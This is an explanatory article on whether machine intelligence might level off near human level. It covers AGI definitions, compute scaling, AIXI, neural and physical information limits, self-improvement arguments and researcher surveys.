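# Does machine intelligence face a ceiling above human level? Physical, informational and technical limits

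## What would it mean for machine intelligence to stop near human level?

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do cognitive work such as reasoning, planning, learning and solving problems. Researchers usually describe its progress by comparison with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means a system that matches a person across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one that goes well beyond that. Whether AGI would lead to superintelligence is disputed. On the smooth-scaling view, capability keeps rising past human level as developers add computing power, data and research, and any ceiling lies far above that level. On the plateau view, progress levels off near human level or modestly above it.

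### Which human?

Published definitions place "human level" at quite different points. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in 2023. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives its levels as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, with a top level for a system better than every human. The restriction to skilled adults matters because the median translator translates far better than the median person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind scale, treats human capabilities as a key reference point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates average human performance from "full" AGI, which does everything the most capable people do, and reserves "superintelligence" for feats beyond any collection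 of humans.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, is the fullest recent treatment of what lies above human level. It defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that beats large, well-organised groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task. These definitions suit the present question best because they leave a wide gap in which a ceiling could fall. "Human level" will therefore mean the level of the median person, and "superintelligence"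 a system that outperforms large expert organisations.

Whether progress has stopped near human level depends heavily on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose it stopped at a system as good as the 99th percentile of experts in every field. No living person has that range, so the system would be far above the median person, but it might still fall short of a large research organisation. Genewein and colleagues place a broadly expert-level system between their two definitions, and people could disagree about whether to call such a system a plateau or superhuman even if they agreed on what it can do.

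Whether machine intelligence stops near human level also depends on whether one counts a single system or many running together. Software copies perfectly, so even if single systems stuck at human level, operators could run millions of them at faster than human speed and have them share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues judge a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at least "when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". This claim is considerably weaker than one about single systems, and they leave open which kinds of task a group of machines would do much better than its members.

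Some researchers would rather not measure machine intelligence against humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is an ill-defined comparator, since people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count or how to combine them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new skills, arguing that human abilities are a specialised collection shaped by evolution and not a natural reference point. Both objections seem right about formal definitions, but in practice it still matters a great deal whether machines end up roughly as useful as an office worker or more capable than an entire scientific field.

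A system's "level" of intelligence is a profile of different abilities, and one ability may stop improving while another continues to improve. *A Definition of AGI* described the systems of late 2025 as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. According to a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a system ahead of people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20 percent contains. The choice of scale can also mislead. The score in *A Definition of AGI* runs from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent represents a well-educated adult, so any system that passes human level will appear to have stopped there.

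### What goes in: effective compute

The case for a continued rise starts with the inputs to AI development. Developers have improved AI systems largely by scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more data with more computation. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Counting FLOPs alone understates progress, because better algorithms get more out of each one. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the amount of computation by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms.

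Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Hardware makers have raised the computation that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year. Investors have raised spending on hardware by about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Researchers have cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3 a year. The factors multiply:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

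The report rounds this down to tenfold a year. Three more years at that pace would bring a factor of 1,000, and ten years a factor of 10 billion.

None of these growth factors is guaranteed to hold. Spending depends on investors' patience and the size of the economy, and its growth looks likely to slow first. The algorithmic factor is hard to measure; the report also cites an estimate nearer 6 than 3, which would put the total above 22-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give about 4.5-fold a year. The report rounds this to fourfold and calculates that a workload that costs a billion dollars in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. That calculation assumes no gain in capability, so even if capability plateaued at today's level, the amount of machine work could keep growing for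 a long time.

How capability responds to these inputs is much less certain. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year is $C(t) = C_0 \cdot 10^t$ after $t$ years. If capability is proportional to $C$, it also grows tenfold a year. If it rises only with the logarithm of $C$, each further step takes ten times as much computation as the last, so capability rises by one step a year. Genewein and colleagues consider both cases possible, as well as anything in between.

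In the logarithmic case, capability climbs steadily as long as the inputs keep multiplying, although people often cite diminishing returns as if they were a ceiling. If growth in effective compute dropped from tenfold to fourfold a year, the capability gain from each tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of 12. Capability would plateau only if it approached some maximum however much compute was used, or if effective compute stopped growing.

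### Three curves

Machine capability could follow three paths over time. It could pass human level and still be rising at the end of any period worth planning for. It could level off near human level or modestly above it. Or it could level off far above human level, in or beyond the range of superintelligence. The smooth-scaling view is compatible with the first and third paths, while the plateau view describes the second.

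No serious party to the dispute believes that machine intelligence can keep growing forever. Genewein and colleagues, who take seriously the possibility of rapid progress beyond human level, include a table of constraints on any superintelligence, from the speed of light to the limits of logic. They also discuss models in which AI systems speed up AI research, so that growth feeds on itself. Some of these models reach infinity in finite time, but they note that in finite systems frictions typically slow growth long before that, producing an S-shaped curve. The disagreement is over how high the ceiling is and which obstacles progress would meet first.

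The S-shape explains why a look at the trend does not settle the matter. The standard formula for such a curve is

$$f(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the rate of early growth and $t_0$ is the moment at which the curve has covered half the height. Well before $t_0$ it is almost exactly exponential, $f(t) \approx L e^{-kt_0} e^{kt}$, and the ceiling enters only through the product $L e^{-kt_0}$. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint therefore fits the early data equally well. For a quantity that doubles every year, a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 3.3 years later give practically the same curve up to now. Measurements can show that a bend has begun, but before the bend they say next to nothing about $L$. Anyone who wants to place the ceiling in advance needs an argument about what would cause it.

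People also mistake a long distance to AGI for a plateau in progress. In late 2024, when critics were saying that language models had stalled, the Second Thoughts blog post *AI is Racing Forward* argued that the debate posed a false choice, because AI could be advancing quickly and still have far to go, like a speedboat crossing the Pacific. The post's list of things AI could not yet do is dated, but the distinction between speed and distance still holds. Evidence of a plateau would have to come from a flattening capability curve, since an expected AGI date that keeps slipping is evidence about distance.

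### The theoretical top of the scale

"The most intelligent possible machine" has an exact meaning in one setting. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report, began *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made each part of it precise.

An agent acts, and an environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. Any game or task can take this form. The rewards in one environment can never add up to more than 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. The range of environments is as wide as it could reasonably be: every one that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all carry equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight each by its simplicity, using its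 Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The intelligence of the agent is the weighted sum

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all such environments. Every extra bit of description halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits counts for about a thousandth, one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.

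The preference for simplicity is Occam's razor, and ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The measure also favors breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment carries little weight and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and mostly repeats that action, scores higher overall.

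AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more credence. After each observation, it updates those credences by Bayes's rule, then takes the action with the greatest expected future reward across all the hypotheses. A specialist can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but by construction no agent has a higher weighted average score across environments. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Programs can approximate it from below and improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains.

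The formula gives some support to the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, with room above us. Nothing in it refers to people, so it contains no barrier at the human level. But it doesn't show how much room there is. In *Universal Intelligence* the human score is unknown, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether it might be unimpressive beside some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain serves the human senses. The scale is also finite by design, because the weights sum to at most 1 and so do the rewards. No agent can score above 1, so the scores of any series of improving agents must level off. This levelling off is compatible with any amount of practical power.

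A deeper problem is that the score depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine, because the length of the shortest program varies with it. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large. They take any fixed way of behaving and choose the reference machine so that AIXI initially gives great weight to the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. AIXI then conforms as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and because it never deviates, it never learns that the hypothesis is false. Such choices of reference machine can bring AIXI's score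 arbitrarily close to the minimum and the score of any computable agent arbitrarily close to the maximum.

These reference machines are contrived, and no one would seriously choose them. But there is no agreed test for which machines are natural, so "the most intelligent possible agent" depends on a convention. The measure is also useless as a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to turn it into one, describes the original as only a theoretical definition. AIXI is best taken as an argument that general ability can be a continuum, but it cannot be used to estimate how far up that continuum a physical machine with limited energy would get.

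### What could set the ceiling

Four kinds of limits could impose an actual ceiling. Physics limits how much information a given volume of matter can hold, how fast and how energy-efficiently it can compute, and how quickly signals cross a large machine. Learning may also be limited, if systems trained on human work cannot surpass it or if increasing their scale stops improving them. Some tasks have a best possible performance, so extra intelligence cannot improve results beyond that point. Finally, progress requires money, chips, electricity, and research ideas that may become harder to find.

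Obstacles to machine intelligence can be hard limits or frictions. A hard limit, such as the speed of light, is a bound that no design can pass because physics or mathematics forbids it. A friction, such as a shortage of electricity, makes progress slower or more expensive but not impossible. Genewein and colleagues pair each bottleneck they list with developments that might counter it, and say it is hard to tell at present which bottlenecks would halt progress for years and which would only slow it.

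A plateau in one system may not be a limit on machine intelligence in general, because many obstacles that completely block one design do not block others. Every practical learning system has built-in assumptions about the world, which make it efficient. If those assumptions rule out the right answer, no amount of computation will let the system find it, but a system with different assumptions might.

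A hard limit does not necessarily matter more than a friction. A bound set by physics may be so far above human level that no machine comes near it for centuries, if ever, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict from their fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing. A friction can stop progress entirely in the logarithmic case above, where each step costs ten times as much as the last and funders eventually decline to pay for the next one.

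## Is there any reason for a ceiling to lie at human level?

A ceiling on machine intelligence could in principle lie anywhere on the scale. A ceiling near human level would be a coincidence unless the human brain has already reached a limit that applies to every thinking system, or machines depend on people in some way that stops them from getting much further.

### The brain as an existence proof

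Human brains show that physical matter can produce human-level intelligence. The research group AI Impacts (2022) argues from this that superhuman AI will very likely arrive at some point. There is no known reason for brains to be near the limit of possible intelligence, and they evolved under constraints that don't apply to machines, such as scarce energy and the need for a head small enough for birth. More capable systems are therefore probably possible, and somebody will probably build them because they would be worth a great deal of money.

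The proof is complicated by the fact that no single brain matches the best human at every task. If a brain could hold only enough information for one career, a machine that could do any career would need far more storage than a brain, and might cost far more. AI Impacts therefore bases the proof on the whole human population, which includes someone who can do each task for the price of their labour. The problem matters less if human level means the median person, since one ordinary brain comes close to that. Large research organisations show that organisation-level intelligence is possible, but there is no example of anything more capable. For superintelligence, the argument depends entirely on the claim that brains are not near a limit.

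Something can also be physically possible but impossible to build. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact sequence of positions that the water in Niagara Falls has taken over the past ten minutes. Nobody could make another waterfall repeat it, because nobody can describe the positions in a usable form or control the water precisely enough. Neither obstacle seems to apply to intelligence, which doesn't require an exact copy of anything, and existing AI systems already do many of the things that brains do.

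The claim about limits is the weak step because it is an argument from ignorance. AI Impacts admits that it has seen no careful accounting of how much room there is above human performance. It also defines "superhuman" modestly, as AI systems that together match people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some, so machines that levelled off a little above human level would qualify. The argument is therefore much stronger against a ceiling exactly at human level than against one slightly higher.

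### Why brains did not keep growing

Biology can help test the claim. If a law of nature stopped brains from growing, it might limit machines too. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by the science writer Douglas Fox, surveys what neuroscientists know about this.

Much of the difficulty in enlarging a brain comes from its wiring. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy at rest, or about 20 watts, and communication takes 80 percent of the energy that the cortex uses. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which pack less densely, so signals have further to travel. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry these signals, are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 percent. If the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain thickened enough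 to keep them equally well connected without extra delay as the brain grew, it would push the halves so far apart that the gain would disappear. Large brains instead divide into specialised modules with few long connections between them. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but according to the article the cow is no smarter.

Primates partly escaped this problem. Their neurons are only slightly larger in larger brains, so a human brain holds about 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. The limit applied to one kind of neuron rather than to all mammal brains, and a change in the cells raised it considerably.

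Smaller neurons and thinner axons would pack more computation into the same skull, but they would be noisier. Neurons generate their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that heat can flip open at random. Stiffer valves would be more reliable but would take more energy to switch, so neurons use large numbers of loose valves, and a few accidental openings rarely set off a pulse. A thin axon has too few valves for this to work. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, calculated with his colleagues that axons become too noisy to function at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100.

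This is the closest the article comes to a hard limit, and it applies to axons made with ion channels. Laughlin doubts that brain function as a whole has a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns: "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it." If so, evolution would stop enlarging the brain once the extra food, heat and delay outweighed the benefit of extra intelligence. That point depends on how hard it is for an ape to find enough food, and a machine connected to a power station faces quite different trade-offs.

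### How far this carries over to machines

The trade-off between information, noise and energy applies to computer chips as well. In 2011 the newest transistors measured 22 nanometres, and Fox warned that at about 10 nanometres a single stray atom of boron could make one unpredictable. But engineers can start again with a different technology, whereas evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. Genewein and colleagues also warn that as models grow, moving data between memory, processors and machines can take longer than the computing itself, which would bring diminishing returns unless hardware designs change. So machines face diminishing returns as brains do, but nothing about silicon makes those returns set in at the 1.4 kilograms of a human brain.

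The differences in speed are large. AI Impacts repeats a comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles, and light carries signals about a million times faster than an axon does. A critic could object that a transistor does much less than a neuron. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to a book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows for this by granting that one neural pulse might take a thousand transistor steps in a row. With a billion steps a second and a hundred pulses a second, the advantage is still

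$$\frac{10^9}{10^2 \times 10^3} = 10^4$$

That would let a machine think 10,000 times faster than a person on 2025 hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure to illustrate what physics allows, not as a prediction. It accounts for a neuron passing on a pulse but not for the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, although they would be surprised if that computation needed many more sequential steps.

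Speed is not the same as intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) suggests in a reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, that a dog might learn to play decently with thousands of years of training, but he concedes that this is speculation until the experiment can be run on a simulated dog. Walsh's argument about dogs is more convincing, but speed helps more when a system can already do the work. A human-level machine running 10,000 times faster would do 100,000 person-years of thinking in a decade, which approaches the output of the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. Whether it matched them would depend on how much large amounts of human-level thinking help to solve hard problems, and on how often the machine had to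 wait for experiments.

Some of the brain's constraints may even have contributed to human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people think much faster than they can communicate, which forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine that communicates very quickly isn't forced to do this and might never develop comparable abstractions. Training on human writing seems to pass on human abstractions to some degree, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, removing this constraint from machines also removes one of the things that made brains intelligent.

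### Could the limit lie just above us?

Walsh also makes the best short case for a nearby limit. Physical laws will limit any thinking machine, and complex systems often develop limits of their own. His example is Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates that implies a maximum of 100 to 250 stable relationships for a human. Intelligence might have similar limits. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are at or close to such a limit, or that it must lie far beyond us.

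In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he was arguing against runaway growth rather than for a plateau at human level. His example of Dunbar's number also counts against such a plateau, because the number rises with brain size, which suggests a limit that rises when a system gets more resources. Yampolskiy agrees that limits exist and lists physical bounds on speed, communication and energy, but replies that they may be too far away to matter in practice.

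Both men are reasoning from ignorance, but not knowing where the ceiling is gives us no reason to expect it near human level. If we knew only that it lay within ten orders of magnitude above the brain, and had no reason to prefer any of them, the chance that it lay in the first would be one in ten. These figures are only illustrative, and a different scale for intelligence would change them. Still, anyone who thinks a nearby ceiling is likely needs a specific reason to think so, and there isn't one in Walsh's argument.

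Walsh argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught us not to think of ourselves as special, so human intelligence is unlikely to be a tipping point beyond which progress explodes. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a personal blog post, uses the same history against the view that progress will level off at human level, which it calls anthropocentric. Both uses seem fair, because if human level is just one point on a long scale, there is no particular reason for progress to explode or stop there.

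One argument that human level is special rests on the Church–Turing thesis, but it ignores time and memory, which account for most of the difference between a good mind and a poor one in practice. Yampolskiy cites the thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a universal computer. On this view, people have already crossed the only threshold there is, and no machine could compute anything that a person couldn't compute eventually. But a cheap home computer with unlimited memory would also count as universal, so the threshold can't mark the top of the scale.

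### Can each generation build a better one?

Even if there is plenty of room above human level, progress could stall there if human-level systems and their makers were not clever enough to go further. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a step-by-step argument that they would be, which Yampolskiy summarises. If one AI system can design a slightly more capable one, and that system can do the same, then enough generations lead to superintelligence. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next system. If each generation improves on the last by a constant fraction $r$, then after $n$ generations intelligence has grown from $I_0$ to

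$$I_n = I_0(1+r)^n$$

and it never levels off until it meets some outside limit. Walsh points out that a system could improve itself forever and still get almost nowhere. If each gain is half the size of the one before, then

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

and intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. The harmonic series also has shrinking terms, but it grows without limit:

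$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = \infty$$

He is right about the mathematics, but the harmonic series takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. A process that grew this way would have no ceiling, but on any useful timescale it would look much like a plateau. The two series are also hard to tell apart early on, since their sums after three terms are 1.75 and 1.83.

Walsh doubts proportionality because skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's own ability to learn. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, got much better at recognising speech but no better at designing learning algorithms, which people had to do. Humans, similarly, find it far easier to learn a new task than to become better learners, and IQ scores have risen only slowly over the last century. Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but replies that a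 system superior to humans in every field would also be superior at AI research.

The comparison with humans is imperfect, because people cannot rewrite their own brains, while Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems can have fast and detailed access to their own code and designs. More importantly, if proportionality fails, that removes only one route upwards. Walsh himself expects that people might still reach superhuman AI by painfully programming much of it themselves, which would slow the rise but not put the ceiling at human level.

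### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize for reasoning benchmarks, gave a different reason to expect a limit in a 2017 essay that Morning Coffee quotes at length. He argues that a brain is intelligent only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture, so a human brain would be badly suited to an octopus's body. High achievement is only loosely related to IQ, which he takes as a sign that circumstances limit people more than their brains do. In his view, most of our intelligence is stored in civilisation, in language, tools and institutions, and no individual has ever designed anything smarter than themselves. He concludes that a better brain alone would gain little, and that intelligence grows only as brains, bodies, environments and cultures develop together, at a roughly linear pace.

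If this is right, it gives a reason for a ceiling near human level, which Walsh's argument does not. An AI system that depends on human culture for its knowledge and on human institutions to put its ideas to use might not get far ahead of them. Training data written by people could produce a similar dependence.

Morning Coffee accepts much of Chollet's premise and uses it to suggest how machines could progress. If they are given sensors, laboratories and other machines to work with, they will have an environment and culture too. It calls the point that nobody has designed anything smarter than themselves circular, because it assumes that what has never happened cannot happen. It also argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus model exceeds any one of its designers in many fields, because a team built it. That seems fair for breadth of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model exceeds the team.

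Chollet's evidence about IQ is a poor guide to what a much larger difference in ability would do, because people differ from each other much less than they differ from chimpanzees. In a group whose members are all fairly similar, luck and upbringing will naturally explain much of who succeeds. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn physics, even with human culture all around them. Chollet's strongest point, that a single system does not get far on its own, supports a limit on isolated systems. But he concludes that intelligence will continue to expand steadily, which rules out an explosion and leaves no obvious place for a plateau.

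### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adopts a "no human ceiling" assumption that AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable human at a given task. From this, the plan concludes that AI systems will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety if that work is to keep pace.

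The plan gives three reasons to doubt that a ceiling lies at human level. Machines have already surpassed the best humans at some tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks. The developers also looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the best humans and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

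The first reason refutes a universal ceiling at human level, but the systems cited for it were narrow specialists with clear measures of success. The argument depends mostly on the second reason. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions in 2024, but by 2026 the evidence was much stronger. Genewein and colleagues list a proof concerning a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which they credit to OpenAI, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Such results put AI systems well above the median person in mathematics and programming, though not necessarily in every field.

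DeepMind's researchers looked for a counterargument and found none, but this is only weak evidence because they may have missed one. Their colleagues' 2026 report describes a possible counterargument. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, proposes an "abstraction barrier": systems trained mainly on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, which could hold any single system at human level. This may explain why the report makes a more cautious claim than the 2025 plan, calling a plateau unlikely "at least" for collectives. The report treats the barrier as a hypothesis, but it is the kind of specific reason that Walsh's argument lacked.

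A safety plan has good reason to assume there is no ceiling at human level, even on thin evidence. If DeepMind prepares for superhuman systems that never arrive, it wastes some effort, but failing to prepare for systems that do arrive could do far more harm. Because the assumption is justified as a precaution, it should not count as a forecast.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected predictions from 2,778 of them in 2023. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is far above the level of the median person, so anyone who expects it rejects a plateau at human level as defined here. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.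 A later edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarizes its findings in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

These forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked instead when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns about such framing effects and adds that optimists about AI may be more likely to enter the field. The gap makes the dates hard to trust, but it casts less doubt on the broader finding that researchers think machines can outperform people at everything, since they gave a date in response to both questions.

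Interviews suggest that researchers disagree mostly about speed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, and that systems could improve their successors. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers that growth would be explosive.

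## How much information can matter hold, and does that limit intelligence?

Every thinking system has to store what it knows in matter, and physics sets a hard limit on how much information a given amount of matter can hold. The best-known form of this limit is the Bekenstein bound. If brains were already close to it, or machines were about to reach it, it could keep intelligence near human level.

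### From black holes to bits

The theoretical physicist Jacob Bekenstein found the bound in the early 1980s while thinking about black holes and entropy. A vast number of arrangements of the molecules in a cup of tea would give the same temperature and mass. Entropy measures how many such arrangements there are. It therefore also measures information, as the number of bits needed to specify the tea's actual arrangement. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls.

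Black holes seemed to break this law. Physicists thought at first that a black hole had no entropy, so anyone who dropped the tea into one would remove the tea's entropy from the universe. Freiberger (2014), in *The limits of information*, an article based on an interview with Bekenstein, explains how he solved the problem. Stephen Hawking had found in 1970 that the area of a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, never shrinks. Bekenstein proposed that this area $A$ measures the black hole's entropy:

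$$S_{BH} = \frac{A}{4L_p^2}$$

where $L_p$ is the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres.

Now suppose that someone gently lowers a package of mass $m$, radius $r$ and entropy $S$ into the black hole. The horizon grows by at least $8\pi Gmr/c^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light, so the entropy of the black hole rises by at least $2\pi Gmr/(c^2L_p^2)$. The world outside loses $S$. The total can't fall, so $S$ can't be larger than that rise. Because $L_p^2 = \hbar G/c^3$, the gravitational constant cancels out. Writing $E$ for the package's total energy $mc^2$ and $R$ for its radius, and dividing by $\ln 2$ to convert to bits, gives the bound:

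$$I \leq \frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

Here $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The argument doesn't depend on what the package is made of, so the bound applies equally to a chip, a brain or a cup of tea. Physicists still disagree on the exact formulation, according to Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound*, but they have several arguments that some bound of this kind must exist.

For an object of mass $M$ in kilograms and radius $R$ in metres, the bound is about $2.577 \times 10^{43} \times M \times R$ bits. A human brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and, if treated as a sphere, a radius of 6.7 centimetres:

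$$2.577 \times 10^{43} \times 1.5 \times 0.067 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{42} \text{ bits}$$

This bound is the most information that a complete description of the brain could require, down to the quantum state of every particle, rather than the brain's memory capacity. Any object of the same size and mass would have the same bound. Nearly all of the description would be irrelevant to thought, and no one knows how to use more than a tiny fraction of this theoretical capacity as memory. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that the bound would theoretically allow a single hydrogen atom to encode 4 million bits.

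### How much of it could be memory?

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), made a more useful estimate. Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, asked how much memory engineers could get out of one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre if they had complete control over it. A system with $N$ distinguishable states can store $\log_2 N$ bits, and entropy counts those states, so the system with the most entropy has the most memory. To maximise entropy, Lloyd turned the whole kilogram into energy and let it fill the litre as radiation. The number of bits then follows

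$$I \propto (rV)^{1/4}E^{3/4}$$

where $V$ is the volume and $r$ depends on how many types of particle share the energy. With photons alone, the answer is $2.13 \times 10^{31}$ bits. Including more types of particle makes little difference, because $r$ would have to be 10,000 times larger to raise the total tenfold.

The Bekenstein bound for the same kilogram and litre is about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits, nearly a hundred billion times Lloyd's estimate. Lloyd's figure is lower because it counts the states that known particles would have in that space. Sandberg calls Lloyd's formula a much stronger bound in practice.

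For a fixed mass, a smaller object can hold less information, so squeezing the kilogram into a smaller space doesn't help. If engineers compressed it into a black hole, it would have a radius of about $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$ metres and hold only $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits. This is exactly the maximum that the Bekenstein formula gives for that mass and radius, and black holes are the only objects known to reach it.

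Even $10^{31}$ bits is probably out of reach, because the radiation would have a temperature of almost 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang". He suggests a more realistic target of one bit per atomic nucleus, which would give about $10^{25}$ bits in a kilogram of ordinary matter. Small quantum computers were already storing single bits on single nuclei and atoms when he wrote, so nothing in physics forbids storing one bit per nucleus.

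Retrieving the information would also be difficult. A computer that read $10^{23}$ bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would need more than 3,000 years. It would have to read many parts of the memory at once, and the equipment for this would take up some of the space saved by the dense storage.

### Brains, chips and DNA

Nobody has measured how much information a whole brain stores, but we can make a rough estimate. Neuroscientists believe that much of what a brain learns is stored in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. If each of its 100 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses and each synapse stores 5 bits, the total is $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or about 60 terabytes. The number of synapses per neuron or the number of bits per synapse could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that error is small compared with the differences in the table below.

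A one-terabyte memory card measuring 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres holds about $5 \times 10^{13}$ bits per cubic centimetre. DNA is far denser. Sandberg gives 32 atoms per bit for pure DNA and about 10 for a molecular memory proposed by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. This memory would record each bit as a hydrogen or fluorine atom on a carbon chain. Drexler estimates that it would hold about $5 \times 10^{21}$ bits per cubic centimetre, allowing for reading equipment. DNA would hold about a third as much if its atoms were packed as tightly.

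| Storage | Bits per cubic centimetre | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop in 2000 | $10^7$ | Lloyd's figure of $10^{10}$ bits, spread over a litre |
| Human brain | $4 \times 10^{11}$ | 5 bits in each of $10^{14}$ synapses (assumed) |
| One-terabyte memory card | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | Capacity divided by volume |
| Pure DNA | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | 32 atoms per bit |
| Drexler's molecular memory | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | About 10 atoms per bit; never built |
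| One bit per nucleus | $10^{22}$ | A kilogram of ordinary matter in a litre |
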